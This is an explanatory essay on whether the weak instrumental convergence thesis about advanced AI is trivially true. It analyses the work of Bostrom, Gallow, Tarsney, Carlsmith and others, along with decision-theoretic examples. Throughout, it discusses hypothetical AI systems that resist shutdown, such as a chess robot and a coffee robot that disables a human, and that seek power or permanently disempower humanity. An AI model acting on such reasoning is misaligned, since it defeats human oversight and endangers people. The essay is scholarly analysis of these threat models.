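# Is the weak instrumental convergence thesis trivially true?

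## What the weak thesis claims and what "trivial" can mean

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. Money, energy, information and continued existence would help an agent that wants to cure a disease, and also one that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea because it seems to allow predictions about machines whose goals nobody knows. The weak instrumental convergence thesis, or weak thesis, is its most modest form, the claim that resources and similar things would help achieve most final goals in most situations. Critics of the idea, and some of the people who have proved theorems about it, have asked whether the weak thesis is trivial, but they have meant several different things by "trivial".

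Suppose Maria wants to be at her sister's wedding for its own sake. Being there is then one of her final goals. A train ticket matters to her only because it helps her get there, so it has instrumental value. Decision theorists would assign utilities to the possible outcomes, say 1 for seeing the whole ceremony, 0.6 for arriving halfway through and 0 for missing it. The train has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and otherwise gets her there halfway through. Its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Her old car has a 90 per cent chance of getting her there on time and a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for the day, so its expected utility is 0.9. An expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks an option with the highest expected utility, would take the train.

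If Maria is given £100, she can get off the train early when it runs late and take a taxi. If the taxi always makes up the lost time, her expected utility rises from 0.92 to 1. Her neighbour, who cares only about restoring an old boat, could spend the same £100 on varnish. A stranger who knew neither of their goals could still have guessed that the money would help. The weak thesis generalises this guess to the claim that some things, such as money, are useful for many different goals.

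### Bostrom's sentence and its two halves

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a robot that cares only about chess (transcript in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these would serve "almost all goals", including chess.

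The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He credited Omohundro with the underlying thought but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals. He listed five convergent values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

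In his definition, Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would be useful to them. He calls certain things convergent in the sense that having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His reason for the inference is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons and act on them, which is why he concentrates on superintelligent agents.

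The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two halves of the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He uses "convergent instrumental value thesis" for the claim that power, technology, resources and so on would likely be instrumentally valuable to a superintelligent agent, and keeps "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that it will likely be instrumentally rational for the agent to pursue them. He thinks it is a mistake to infer the second claim from the first. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

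Maria's case is similar. Suppose she would have to earn the £100 by working a morning shift, with a one in ten chance that the shift overruns and she misses the wedding. Taking the shift has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.92 for just boarding the train. The money would help her, but she would be wrong to pursue it. Gallow finds that people confuse these two ideas when they talk about what an AI "will be incentivised" to do. The phrase can mean that something would help the AI or that the AI should pursue it, so a speaker can defend the first, easier claim and then rely on the second.

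Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's sentence at the same place and adds a stronger claim about the degree of pursuit. His illustration is money. It would further many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people are happy to draw a salary, many fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument that power-seeking AI will end in catastrophe has to show that artificial agents would go that far. The terms line up like this:

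| Claim | Gallow's name | Thorstad's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak thesis:** resources and similar things would help achieve most final goals in most situations | Convergent instrumental value thesis | Goal Realization |
| **Pursuit claim:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek those things | Instrumental convergence thesis | Goal Pursuit |
| **Catastrophic pursuit claim:** they are likely to seek them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity | No separate name | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

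Gallow's version differs slightly from the pursuit claim because it is about what it would be rational to pursue. It implies a claim about what agents will seek only if we assume they are rational.

Authors disagree about which of these is "the" thesis. Bostrom's abstract contains only the pursuit half, as does the summary of his view in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2016), which sets out one of the early mathematical models of the idea. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, defines the thesis by usefulness alone. Its example is a theorem-proving AI that could spend money on research assistants or computing infrastructure. The survey adds only after the definition that, given the thesis, "we might expect" advanced systems to pursue such subgoals. Thorstad quotes a 2024 paper by Leonard Dung that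 also defines the thesis by usefulness.

The claim that instrumental convergence is trivially true is therefore hard to assess until the speaker says which half of the thesis they mean. It may be a fair comment on the usefulness half, but it is much less plausible for the pursuit half, since no definition of "money" settles whether a future machine will try to acquire it.

### What "most", "helps" and "resources" have to mean

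Even the usefulness half of the thesis is neither true nor false until someone defines its terms. "Most goals" is the hardest term to define. There are infinitely many possible final goals, and Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. Counting goals therefore can't show which act most of them favour, so "most" needs a weighting, a rule for how much each goal counts.

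In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) weights possible goals by imagining that an agent draws its goals from a lottery. The lottery meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the odds unchanged, so no outcome is favoured in advance. The goals have some chance of falling in any region of the space of possible utility assignments. And the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero, since such an agent would in effect have no goals. Tarsney calls an expected-utility maximiser with goals drawn this way a random agent. "Most goals favour X" then means that a random agent is more likely than not to favour X.

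That is a sensible way to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, but someone might instead mean most of the goals that real systems are likely to have, a point the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has stressed. Human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain those goals, so instrumental convergence might, as Bales and colleagues observe, hold for possible goals in general but be irrelevant to the systems that people build. Bostrom's wording is looser than either reading, since a "wide range" of goals can fall well short of a majority. Bales and colleagues explain that they use a similar phrase, "wide variety", because resources help little with some goals, such as the goal of doing nothing. "Most situations" is harder to make precise, because Gallow knows of a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's possible desires but not over the decisions it might face.

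"Helps" can also mean several things. Bostrom's phrase about the chances of realising a goal suits goals that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve. For a goal that comes in degrees, such as proving as many theorems as possible, a rise in expected utility is the better measure. Whether a resource helps can also depend on what the agent must do to get it. The £100 helps Maria if it is a gift, but not if she has to work a risky shift for it. After the first £100, a further million does nothing more to get her to the wedding, so it "helps" her only if the word means "does no harm". In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and has made them, could still use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, and the agent would keep going only while it had nothing better to do.

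The claim that resources are useful is circular if a resource is defined as whatever would further the agent's goal, because no resource could then be useless. A pile of timber would be a resource for the neighbour with the boat but not for Maria. Gallow notes that some definitions of "power" have the same problem. We can avoid it by defining resources as things an observer can identify without knowing the agent's goal, such as money, energy or computing power. The claim could then be false. Bostrom ties the broad usefulness of matter and free energy to mature technology, which could turn them to almost any purpose. An agent without that technology might own a mountain of iron ore and be no closer to its goal.

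Depending on these choices, the same half-sentence can reasonably be read as very different claims. It could mean that a gift of money the agent is free to ignore will not lower its expected utility, which is close to certain. It could also mean that money would raise the chances of most goals that engineers will give to machines, even after accounting for what the agent must give up to get it. This second reading is a conjecture about engineers, machines and prices.

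Tarsney's use of "weakly" can also mislead here. He calls a ranking of situations "weakly instrumentally convergent" when a random agent, choosing between two acts, is at least as likely to take the one that leads to the higher-ranked situation as the other. An even chance is therefore enough. "Strictly" means more likely, and "absolutely" means with probability 1. Because his definition concerns what an idealised agent chooses, it is closer to the pursuit claim than to the weak thesis.

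### Four charges behind one word

Someone who calls a claim trivial may mean that it is true because of what its words mean, that it can be proved without observation, that it is too obvious to doubt, or that it implies nothing about what anyone will do. Different evidence is relevant to each sense, and a claim can be trivial in one sense but not in others.

The sentence "an oologist studies birds' eggs" is analytic, or true by meaning, because "oologist" is just the word for a person who does this. The sentence isn't obvious, since most people have never met the word. It is also informative about behaviour, because anyone who learns that a neighbour is an oologist learns something about how she spends her time. But a sentence that is true by meaning can be proved without observation, and nobody who understands this one needs to watch oologists to know that it is true.

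The reverse holds only on a controversial view of mathematics. If 23 people each pick one of 365 days at random, it is slightly more likely than not that at least two of them will pick the same day. A short calculation proves this without any observation, yet the result surprises most people, and it is a forecast of what people who pick at random will do. Reflecting on the meanings of "pick" and "day" is not enough to reach it. Tarsney defends his first results in a similar way. He allows that they might seem "too trivial to be interesting" but denies that they are tautologies, except perhaps in a sense that would make every mathematical truth a tautology.

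Obviousness depends on the audience. It is obvious that people who touch a hot stove pull their hands away, but this is a claim about behaviour that people know from experience, and it is neither true by definition nor provable by calculation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found that Omohundro's claims struck some readers as obvious and others as preposterous. They put Marvin Minsky on one side and Mark Waser on the other. Minsky, an AI pioneer, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers, while Waser held that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected their own theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's claims obvious. The proofs are the same for both groups, so provability and obviousness must be different properties. Waser's doubts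 were about how intelligent machines would behave, and one can share them while finding it obvious that resources are useful.

A claim can be informative without implying anything about behaviour. Take the claim that lemons cure scurvy. It isn't true by definition, nobody could have proved it by reasoning alone, and it was far enough from obvious that the naval surgeon James Lind ran a trial in 1747 to compare remedies. But nothing follows from it about whether sailors will eat lemons, and the Royal Navy did not make lemon juice a general issue until 1795. The weak thesis is also about what would help, so by itself it implies nothing about behaviour, and this would be so even if it had taken a century of experiments to establish. It can still be useful for forecasting, just as the fact about scurvy supports a prediction of what sailors would eat when combined with facts about what they wanted,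 what they believed and what lemons cost.

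## The case that it is true by definition

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI systems with the wrong objectives would by default try to gain power over people. He starts from the observation that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". This supports the view that the weak thesis is empty, because if power is useful by definition, then saying that power would help most agents only explains what "power" means and adds no information about agents.

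The same complaint applies to the other things that are useful according to the thesis. The usual explanation of why survival would help an agent whose goal we don't know appeals to power. Tarsney reasons that a living agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while a dead one has none, and he counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. But if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's goals, as it often does in ordinary speech, then the explanation is only that resources help agents achieve their goals because they make agents better able to achieve their goals. No discovery about machines, markets or physics could refute that, so it can't support a forecast about them. Tarsney later replaces the ordinary notion of power with formal ones.

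The breadth of the thesis adds to the suspicion. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whose version of the thesis is that things like survival and resources are useful for "almost any final goal". Whether something is useful normally depends on what an agent wants, so a claim that it is useful for almost any goal can seem to follow from the meanings of the words alone.

### What "power" could mean

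Whether the thesis is trivially true depends on the definition of "power". Gallow considers defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. On that definition, it follows that power is useful. An ability without costs can't leave its owner worse off, since being worse off would be a cost, and an ability to pursue one's ends effectively helps with those ends. Neither point depends on facts about the owner, so the claim that power is useful is then analytic.

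Gallow thinks this makes the claim easy to establish and, for the same reason, uninteresting. He compares cost-free power to cost-free birthday candles. If a box of candles took up none of Maria's space, money or attention, having it could not make her worse off and might one day be useful. The same is true of a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena. Yet nobody concludes that building a superintelligence would by default lead to a world of "birthday-candle-wielding, Macarena-dancing robots".

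The comparison slightly understates how useful power is. Free candles don't hinder any goal, but they help with only a few, whereas the ability to achieve one's ends helps with every goal. However, nobody can say what this ability consists of until they know the goal. A stranger can recognise a candle without knowing what Maria wants, but to recognise her power, in Gallow's sense, the stranger would have to find out that she is going to a wedding and then look up the trains.

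Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe a related notion, "goal robust power", which means being able to reach one's goal even if circumstances change. In their example, two people are on their way to an airport, and the one with money for a taxi has more power because she can change her plan if the bus breaks down. But money isn't especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a doctorate in finance won't get anyone a part in a Hollywood film. Even people with the same goal can need different things. If two commuters both want to get to work on time every day, a car will be much more useful to the one who can drive.

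This dependence on the goal complicates an argument about risk. Gallow points out that if an agent's power is relative to its ends, we have no reason to think that a machine's power and humanity's power are zero-sum, with one side losing whatever the other gains. If a machine's only goal is to keep a lighthouse lamp burning and a village's only goal is to bring its fishing boats home, a brighter lamp would increase the power of both. Worries about AI concern a different kind of power, which people can lose to machines. Levinstein and Rushing call it "resource control power", the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions. They think an AI system with goals would predictably seek goal robust power, but find it much less clear that it would seek resource control power.

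The most damaging version of the charge, discussed under the heading "A Pun on Power", is that "power" is used in two senses. The weak thesis is hard to dispute if "power" means the ability to achieve one's own ends, but alarming if it means control over what people need. Switching from the first meaning to the second can make the alarming claim look as certain as a tautology.

Carlsmith himself, unlike Gallow, uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever tends to help many different agents achieve many different objectives in their environment. Power in this sense doesn't depend on any one agent's goal, although it does depend on which objectives we have in mind. (Levinstein and Rushing have a similar notion, "goal agnostic power", and observe that what counts as power of this kind varies with the observer's opinions about what the agent is likely to want.) With Carlsmith's definition, the sentence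 "power is useful for many different objectives" is true by definition, without the "almost". But whether anything is power in this sense is still a factual question. If every tool served only one goal, nothing would qualify. Similarly, a panacea cures every disease by definition, but there may not be one. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence opens by claiming that such widely useful things do exist, and that we can identify several whose attainment would serve a wide range of goals.

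Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Other things equal, having more options makes it more likely that the agent can reach an outcome it prefers. Much of the mathematical work on instrumental convergence uses a similar definition. An observer can count options without knowing what the agent wants, at least in a game or toy model where the designer has settled what counts as one option. But under this definition, power is no longer useful by definition. Five trains that all arrive after the ceremony give Maria more options than one that arrives before it, but they are worse for her.

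A weaker claim does follow. If the railway adds a sixth train to the five and having more options isn't itself a burden, Maria's best available choice can't get worse, because she can still take any of the original five. This argument requires the larger set of options to contain the smaller one, so it doesn't apply to two sets that merely differ in size. Gallow finds the thesis less clearly true on this definition because having more options may itself be a burden.

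We could instead replace the abstract noun with a list of specific things. Carlsmith does this as well, with a list that includes money, material goods, computing power, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Here he no longer appeals to definitions, but says that such resources are "empirically" useful for a very wide variety of objectives. He is right to treat their usefulness as empirical, because a change in the world can make a resource useless without changing the meaning of the word for it. A data centre whose electricity supply has failed for good is no help to its owner, although it contains as many processors as before, just as iron ore is no help to an agent without the technology to use it.

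Writers can easily slip back into the circular usage. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for avoiding being seen and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. The hiders had no obvious use for ramps, but they learned to lock them in their room so that the seekers couldn't use them to get past the hiders' defences. Carlsmith calls the blocks and ramps "resources" in the sense that what the agents did with them could matter a lot to the reward. Under that definition, it is unsurprising that resources mattered. The experiment's result isn't circular, though, because anyone could have identified the blocks and ramps before training, and the agents might have learned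 to win without touching them.

### A safe premise in a risky argument

Carlsmith could accept that the usefulness of power is close to a tautology and deny that this is a fault. People normally object to a premise because it is doubtful, and an argument is no weaker for having a premise that nobody could reject. For example, an alibi relies on the premise that nobody can be in two places at once. The jury won't dispute that, but it still has to decide whether the witness really saw the defendant somewhere else at the time of the crime.

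The doubtful matters in Carlsmith's argument are in six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand what power over people would bring them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
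4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless.
6. This outcome will be an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

He assigns a probability to each premise, and one can reject any of them while agreeing that power is useful. Thorstad explains that the usefulness of power is meant to support the third and fourth premises. Defenders of the argument say that AI systems will seek power because it is valuable to agents with many different goals, and that safe systems will be hard to build because it is difficult to find a useful goal that power wouldn't serve.

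Carlsmith also does not regard instrumental convergence as a whole as true by definition. He uses the name for a prediction that if an advanced system sometimes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. He calls this "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim", and applies the phrase "almost by definition" to his starting point, the usefulness of power, and not to the prediction. He describes how the prediction could fail. An AI system in charge of an electrical grid might plan cleverly to supply only one of two towns, against its designers' wishes, and still never consider a plan to gain influence over people, perhaps because its training had discouraged that way of thinking. Or it might consider such plans and rank them very low.

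This defence works, but it concedes that the thesis is no evidence about what AI systems are like, since it would be true whatever they were like. Suppose that an engineer expects the grid system to leave people alone. The tautology gives her no reason to change her mind, because it is equally true of a grid system that plots against its operators and of one that doesn't. Only evidence about the system's objectives, planning and training could persuade her. A defender of the argument who takes this line can keep the premise, but should stop presenting it as a discovery about intelligent agents.

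Carlsmith's later premises are about power over humans. If the premise that is true by definition is only about an agent's ability to achieve its own ends, the argument needs another premise to connect the two. It must add that, for most of the goals a machine might have, this ability would come from controlling people or the things people need. That premise is not true by definition, and Levinstein and Rushing are agnostic about it. They can imagine an AI system for which taking over the world would be among the best methods available, perhaps because it saw humans as a threat to its survival or needed great quantities of a raw material that people also need. They can equally imagine one with no physical presence that would rather have humans around to trade with.

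Carlsmith worries about a similar shift in the meaning of "planning". Predictions about power-seeking need a strong notion of planning, where a system that can see that power would promote its objectives will generally act on that fact. He warns that people may use a weaker notion at one point in their reasoning and a stronger one at another, and he thinks this part of the argument is among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

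### Fitness and primary goods

Biologists and political philosophers have faced similar complaints, and comparing their disputes with this one suggests a way to test the weak thesis.

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and it became a common summary of Darwin's theory of natural selection. Opponents of the theory objected that if the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that reproduce most, the phrase means only that the organisms that reproduce most reproduce most. Biologists have often encouraged this objection. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry). The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought for a time that the theory was close to a tautology and could not be tested, but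 he recanted in 1977.

Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a probabilistic tendency to leave offspring, which an organism has even if it never leaves any. If a hiker treads on one of two genetically identical plants in the same meadow before it sets seed, the other plant leaves more offspring, but it was not fitter. Fitness on this account can differ from reproductive success, so counting seedlings isn't enough to tell which plant was fitter.

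The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares fitness with properties such as fragility. We explain what "fragile" means by what tends to happen to fragile things, but a glass is fragile because of what it is made of, even if nobody ever drops it. According to the entry, the tautology charge therefore rests on the mistaken demand that we always define a cause without mentioning its effects. If so, the mention of success is not enough reason to dismiss a definition of power.

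The propensity definition also faces an objection, raised in *Fitness as a Function*, that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves and at best points to an explanation. Saying that salt is soluble, for example, does little to explain why it disappears in water. A better explanation is that water molecules pull its ions apart.

Propensities to reproduce are also hard to measure. The encyclopedia entry borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which two types of organism both average two offspring a year. One has exactly two every year, while the other has one in odd years and three in even years. If each generation lives for a year, one founder of the steady type has 2 × 2 = 4 descendants after two years, and one founder of the variable type has 1 × 3 = 3. The steady type is fitter, so a measure of fitness must account for variance as well as averages,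 and biologists have found further statistical features that matter in particular circumstances. Brandon's formula for expected fitness therefore contains a term whose form nobody can specify before studying each case. A biologist who fills in this term may be relying on the facts about selection that the theory should explain, and the theory would then risk being trivial again.

Elliott Sober and some other philosophers think that fitness belongs to traits or populations, because they think an individual organism's fitness cannot be known and is useless for prediction. Their view is appealing because an individual lives only once, whereas thousands of moths can share a wing colour. A biologist can therefore estimate the colour's effect in one wood and check the estimate in another.

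In political philosophy, the dispute was about what people want. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or their idea of a good life. To compare principles, these people need a measure of advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's aims. Rawls uses "primary goods", which are things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. A researcher faces a similar problem when guessing what would be useful to a machine with unknown goals.

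Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that these goods do not serve all conceptions of the good equally. Extra wealth, for example, does far more for a merchant's plans than for the would-be monk's. Schwartz could raise this objection only because Rawls had named particular goods. If he had said that the primary good is whatever advances a person's plans, no monk could have been a counterexample, but nobody could have used the theory to compare two societies.

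Rawls allowed that some people might not want more of these goods, and he answered that nobody has to accept more than they wish. This protects the monk from harm, but it makes wealth useful to him only in the weak sense that anything he is free to refuse is useful. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls counted his account of primary goods among the weaknesses of the original book. He redescribed them as what people need as free and equal citizens, so the list rests on an ideal of the person and no longer on rationality alone.

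### Can we identify the means without looking at the success?

Both disputes depend on whether we can identify the means independently of the success they are supposed to explain. The history of "fitness" shows that this requires independent evidence but not an independent definition. "Fitness" can mean a tendency to reproduce, as long as biologists can tell which moths are fitter before counting their offspring.

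In chess, the claim that the player in the better position tends to win is true by definition if a better position is just one from which a player is more likely to win. The claim that the player who controls the centre tends to win is substantive, because a spectator can see who controls the centre without knowing the result. Control of the centre can serve as a sign of a better position, but only actual games can show how reliable that sign is. Levinstein and Rushing, who use chess to explain goal robust power, add that the player's abilities heavily affect which positions consistently lead to victory.

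The weak thesis fails this test if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends and we can detect that ability only by seeing what the agent has achieved. It passes if we can measure power in some other way, as we easily can when power means money, energy or computing power. The interesting claim is then that agents with more money or more processors can achieve more of what they want, and we have already seen that this claim is about the world.

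Other items on Bostrom's list need more care. "Better technology" is useful by definition if "better" means better for achieving one's goals, but not if it means faster chips or stronger alloys. Cognitive enhancement raises the same difficulty, because some people use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals. Carlsmith avoids the problem here by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he explicitly sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives". We could test a machine's memory or powers of deduction without knowing its goals, and how much a better memory helps would be a further question. Checking whether an agent has kept its final goals requires knowing what they are, but not whether the agent has achieved them.

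Survival looks like the hardest item to doubt. Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI system would probably want to ensure its own survival, or that of a successor with the same ends, because no goal will be pursued without an agent present. That reason is nearly true by definition, since pursuit requires a pursuer. But the weak thesis is about whether goals are achieved, and a goal can be achieved without anyone pursuing it. If a man wants a tree in his garden to outlive him, it may well do so without his help. An engineer can check whether a machine is still running without checking whether its goal has been achieved, so survival passes the test. How much survival helps depends on how often the same result would have come about without the machine.

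## The case that it is a mathematical result that still informs

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that a machine's reason to keep itself running follows from mathematics. He argued this in a 2019 Facebook discussion, later reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His main opponents were Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They had just published an article claiming that people overestimate the threat of accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

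Russell replied that it was "trivial" to construct a model in which a robot rewarded only for delivering coffee would disable a human. His model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. A human might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the human. With a reward of 1 and a 10 per cent chance that the human intervenes, the robot's expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is better whenever the chance of intervention is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any hostility. Russell thought LeCun could have no answer to this, "because it's a simple mathematical observation".

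LeCun said that he understood the argument but that it was relevant only in "a fantasy world", where people are smart enough to design super-intelligent machines and stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared it to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but carmakers fit brakes. He argued that designers would put safeguards into the objective and could add more when they saw bad behaviour. The robot's reason to survive would also disappear once it had delivered the coffee. If the safeguards failed, people could still physically attack the machine or build a specialised one to stop it. Zador doubted that pressing the button was the best plan, because humans might retaliate. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3.

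Suppose the designers subtract 0.5 from the robot's reward if it harms anyone. Pressing the button is then worth only 0.5, so the robot should leave it alone, which is worth 0.9. The penalty has to be large enough, though. If the human were 60 per cent likely to intervene, leaving the button alone would be worth only 0.4, and the robot should still press it. This doesn't refute Russell, who was describing a robot with no such penalty. But LeCun and Zador were asking whether real robots would be like that one, and no calculation inside the model can settle that. When Russell addressed their question, he turned to evidence about designers. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer maximised clicks, and Russell replied that the company had therefore earlier put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

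Russell also chose the robot's goal and situation. The weak thesis is about most goals and most situations, so a theorem that supports it can't assume a particular goal.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's situation without mentioning what the agent wants. He represents it as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. Each path through the tree ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, so it fixes a probability for each outcome. He calls this list of probabilities a lottery, which is different from the draw that gives a random agent its goals. If Maria takes the train, her lottery is an 80 per cent chance of seeing the whole ceremony, a 20 per cent chance of seeing half of it and no chance of missing it. Driving gives her another lottery. Tossing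 a coin to decide between them would give her a third, with chances of 85, 10 and 5 per cent.

An expected-utility maximiser picks the best lottery available, so it values a situation for the set of lotteries it can choose from there. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. An observer can work out this range without knowing the agent's goal, which is not true of power defined as "the ability to achieve one's ends".

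A random agent that finds two options equally good chooses between them at random. Tarsney requires his results to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his three conditions. He proves four propositions, each about a different way one range of lotteries can be wider than another.

Imagine a canteen with two counters. The left counter serves only soup, and the right counter serves soup or curry. A third outcome is getting no lunch. Every lottery available on the left is also available on the right, and the right offers some that the left does not. Tarsney calls this relation inclusion. According to Proposition 1, a random agent is more likely to choose the situation with the larger set of lotteries.

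Half of the proof is very easy, and Tarsney calls it trivial. Every lottery available to the agent on the left is also available on the right, so going right can't be worse. The other half has to show that a random agent has a nonzero probability of finding the right strictly better. An agent can mix its strategies by tossing coins, so the smaller set of lotteries, the one on the left, contains every lottery that lies between any two of its members. A theorem in geometry then implies that a flat boundary can separate this set from any lottery outside it. An agent whose utility rises across the boundary towards the outside lottery prefers that lottery to everything in the smaller set. Agents with slightly different utilities have the same preference, so they fill a region of the space of possible goals, and every such region has nonzero probability. These agents always choose the larger set.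 All the others either prefer it too or are indifferent and choose at random, so a random agent chooses the larger set more than half the time.

Suppose that in the canteen example the utilities of soup and curry are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of random agents prefer curry, and all of them go right. The other half prefer soup, which they can get at either counter, so half of them go right. A random agent therefore goes right 75 per cent of the time. Proposition 1 falls short of absolute convergence, which requires a probability of 1, because some soup lovers don't go right.

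Proposition 2 does establish absolute convergence, but for a more demanding relation he calls interiority, in which the smaller set must lie inside the larger one with room to spare in every direction. Suppose another canteen serves soup, curry or pie at random, each with probability one third. A customer with a voucher can name one dish and raise its probability to a half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. She can still get the original odds by naming a dish at random, and she can also shift the odds towards any dish she likes.

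Everyone who isn't indifferent between all three dishes is better off with the voucher. Someone who wants only curry can raise her chance of getting it from a third to a half. Someone who likes soup and curry equally but hates pie can name soup, which cuts her chance of getting pie from a third to a quarter. The general proof works the same way, starting from the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. The larger set extends past that lottery in every direction, so the agent can always do better there by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

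Inclusion and interiority both require one set to contain the other, but agents often have to choose between sets that don't overlap. One counter might serve only soup, and another only curry or pie. Tarsney compares such sets by relabelling the outcomes. If we swap the labels "soup" and "curry", the single dish on the first counter becomes one of the two on the second. A random agent's goals favour no dish, so the agent is as likely to prefer a set to its relabelled copy as the other way round. Adding options to the copy can't make the copy worse. By Proposition 3, a random agent is therefore at least as likely to choose the set that contains the other after relabelling. In this example, each of the three dishes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it would choose the second counter two times in three.

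Proposition 3 doesn't guarantee that the chance is better than even, and Tarsney gives a counterexample. Going up gives the agent outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives it a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down offers a copy of the option above and one more. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up, and the extra option is useful only to agents that prefer B to A, which would have gone down anyway, so the odds are exactly even.

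Proposition 4 restores a better-than-even chance that the agent will choose the larger set when the relabelled set fits inside it with room on every side. This choice still isn't certain, because the agent may most want the one thing that only the smaller set offers. Tarsney also proves that no such ranking can compare every pair of situations, which limits how often these results yield a prediction.

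### What an agent would pay

Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary. One of his replies to the charge of triviality is that they have consequences for what an agent would give up. If a position is strictly better for an agent, the agent should be willing to sacrifice something or take some risk to reach it.

Suppose a customer in the first canteen values soup at 0.4, curry at 0.9 and no lunch at 0. There is a probability *p* that the right counter will run out of food before she is served, by which time the left one will have closed. Going right is then worth (1 − *p*) × 0.9 to her, compared with 0.4 for the soup on the left. She should go right, where she can choose between two dishes, as long as *p*, her chance of going hungry, is below 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 55.6 per cent.

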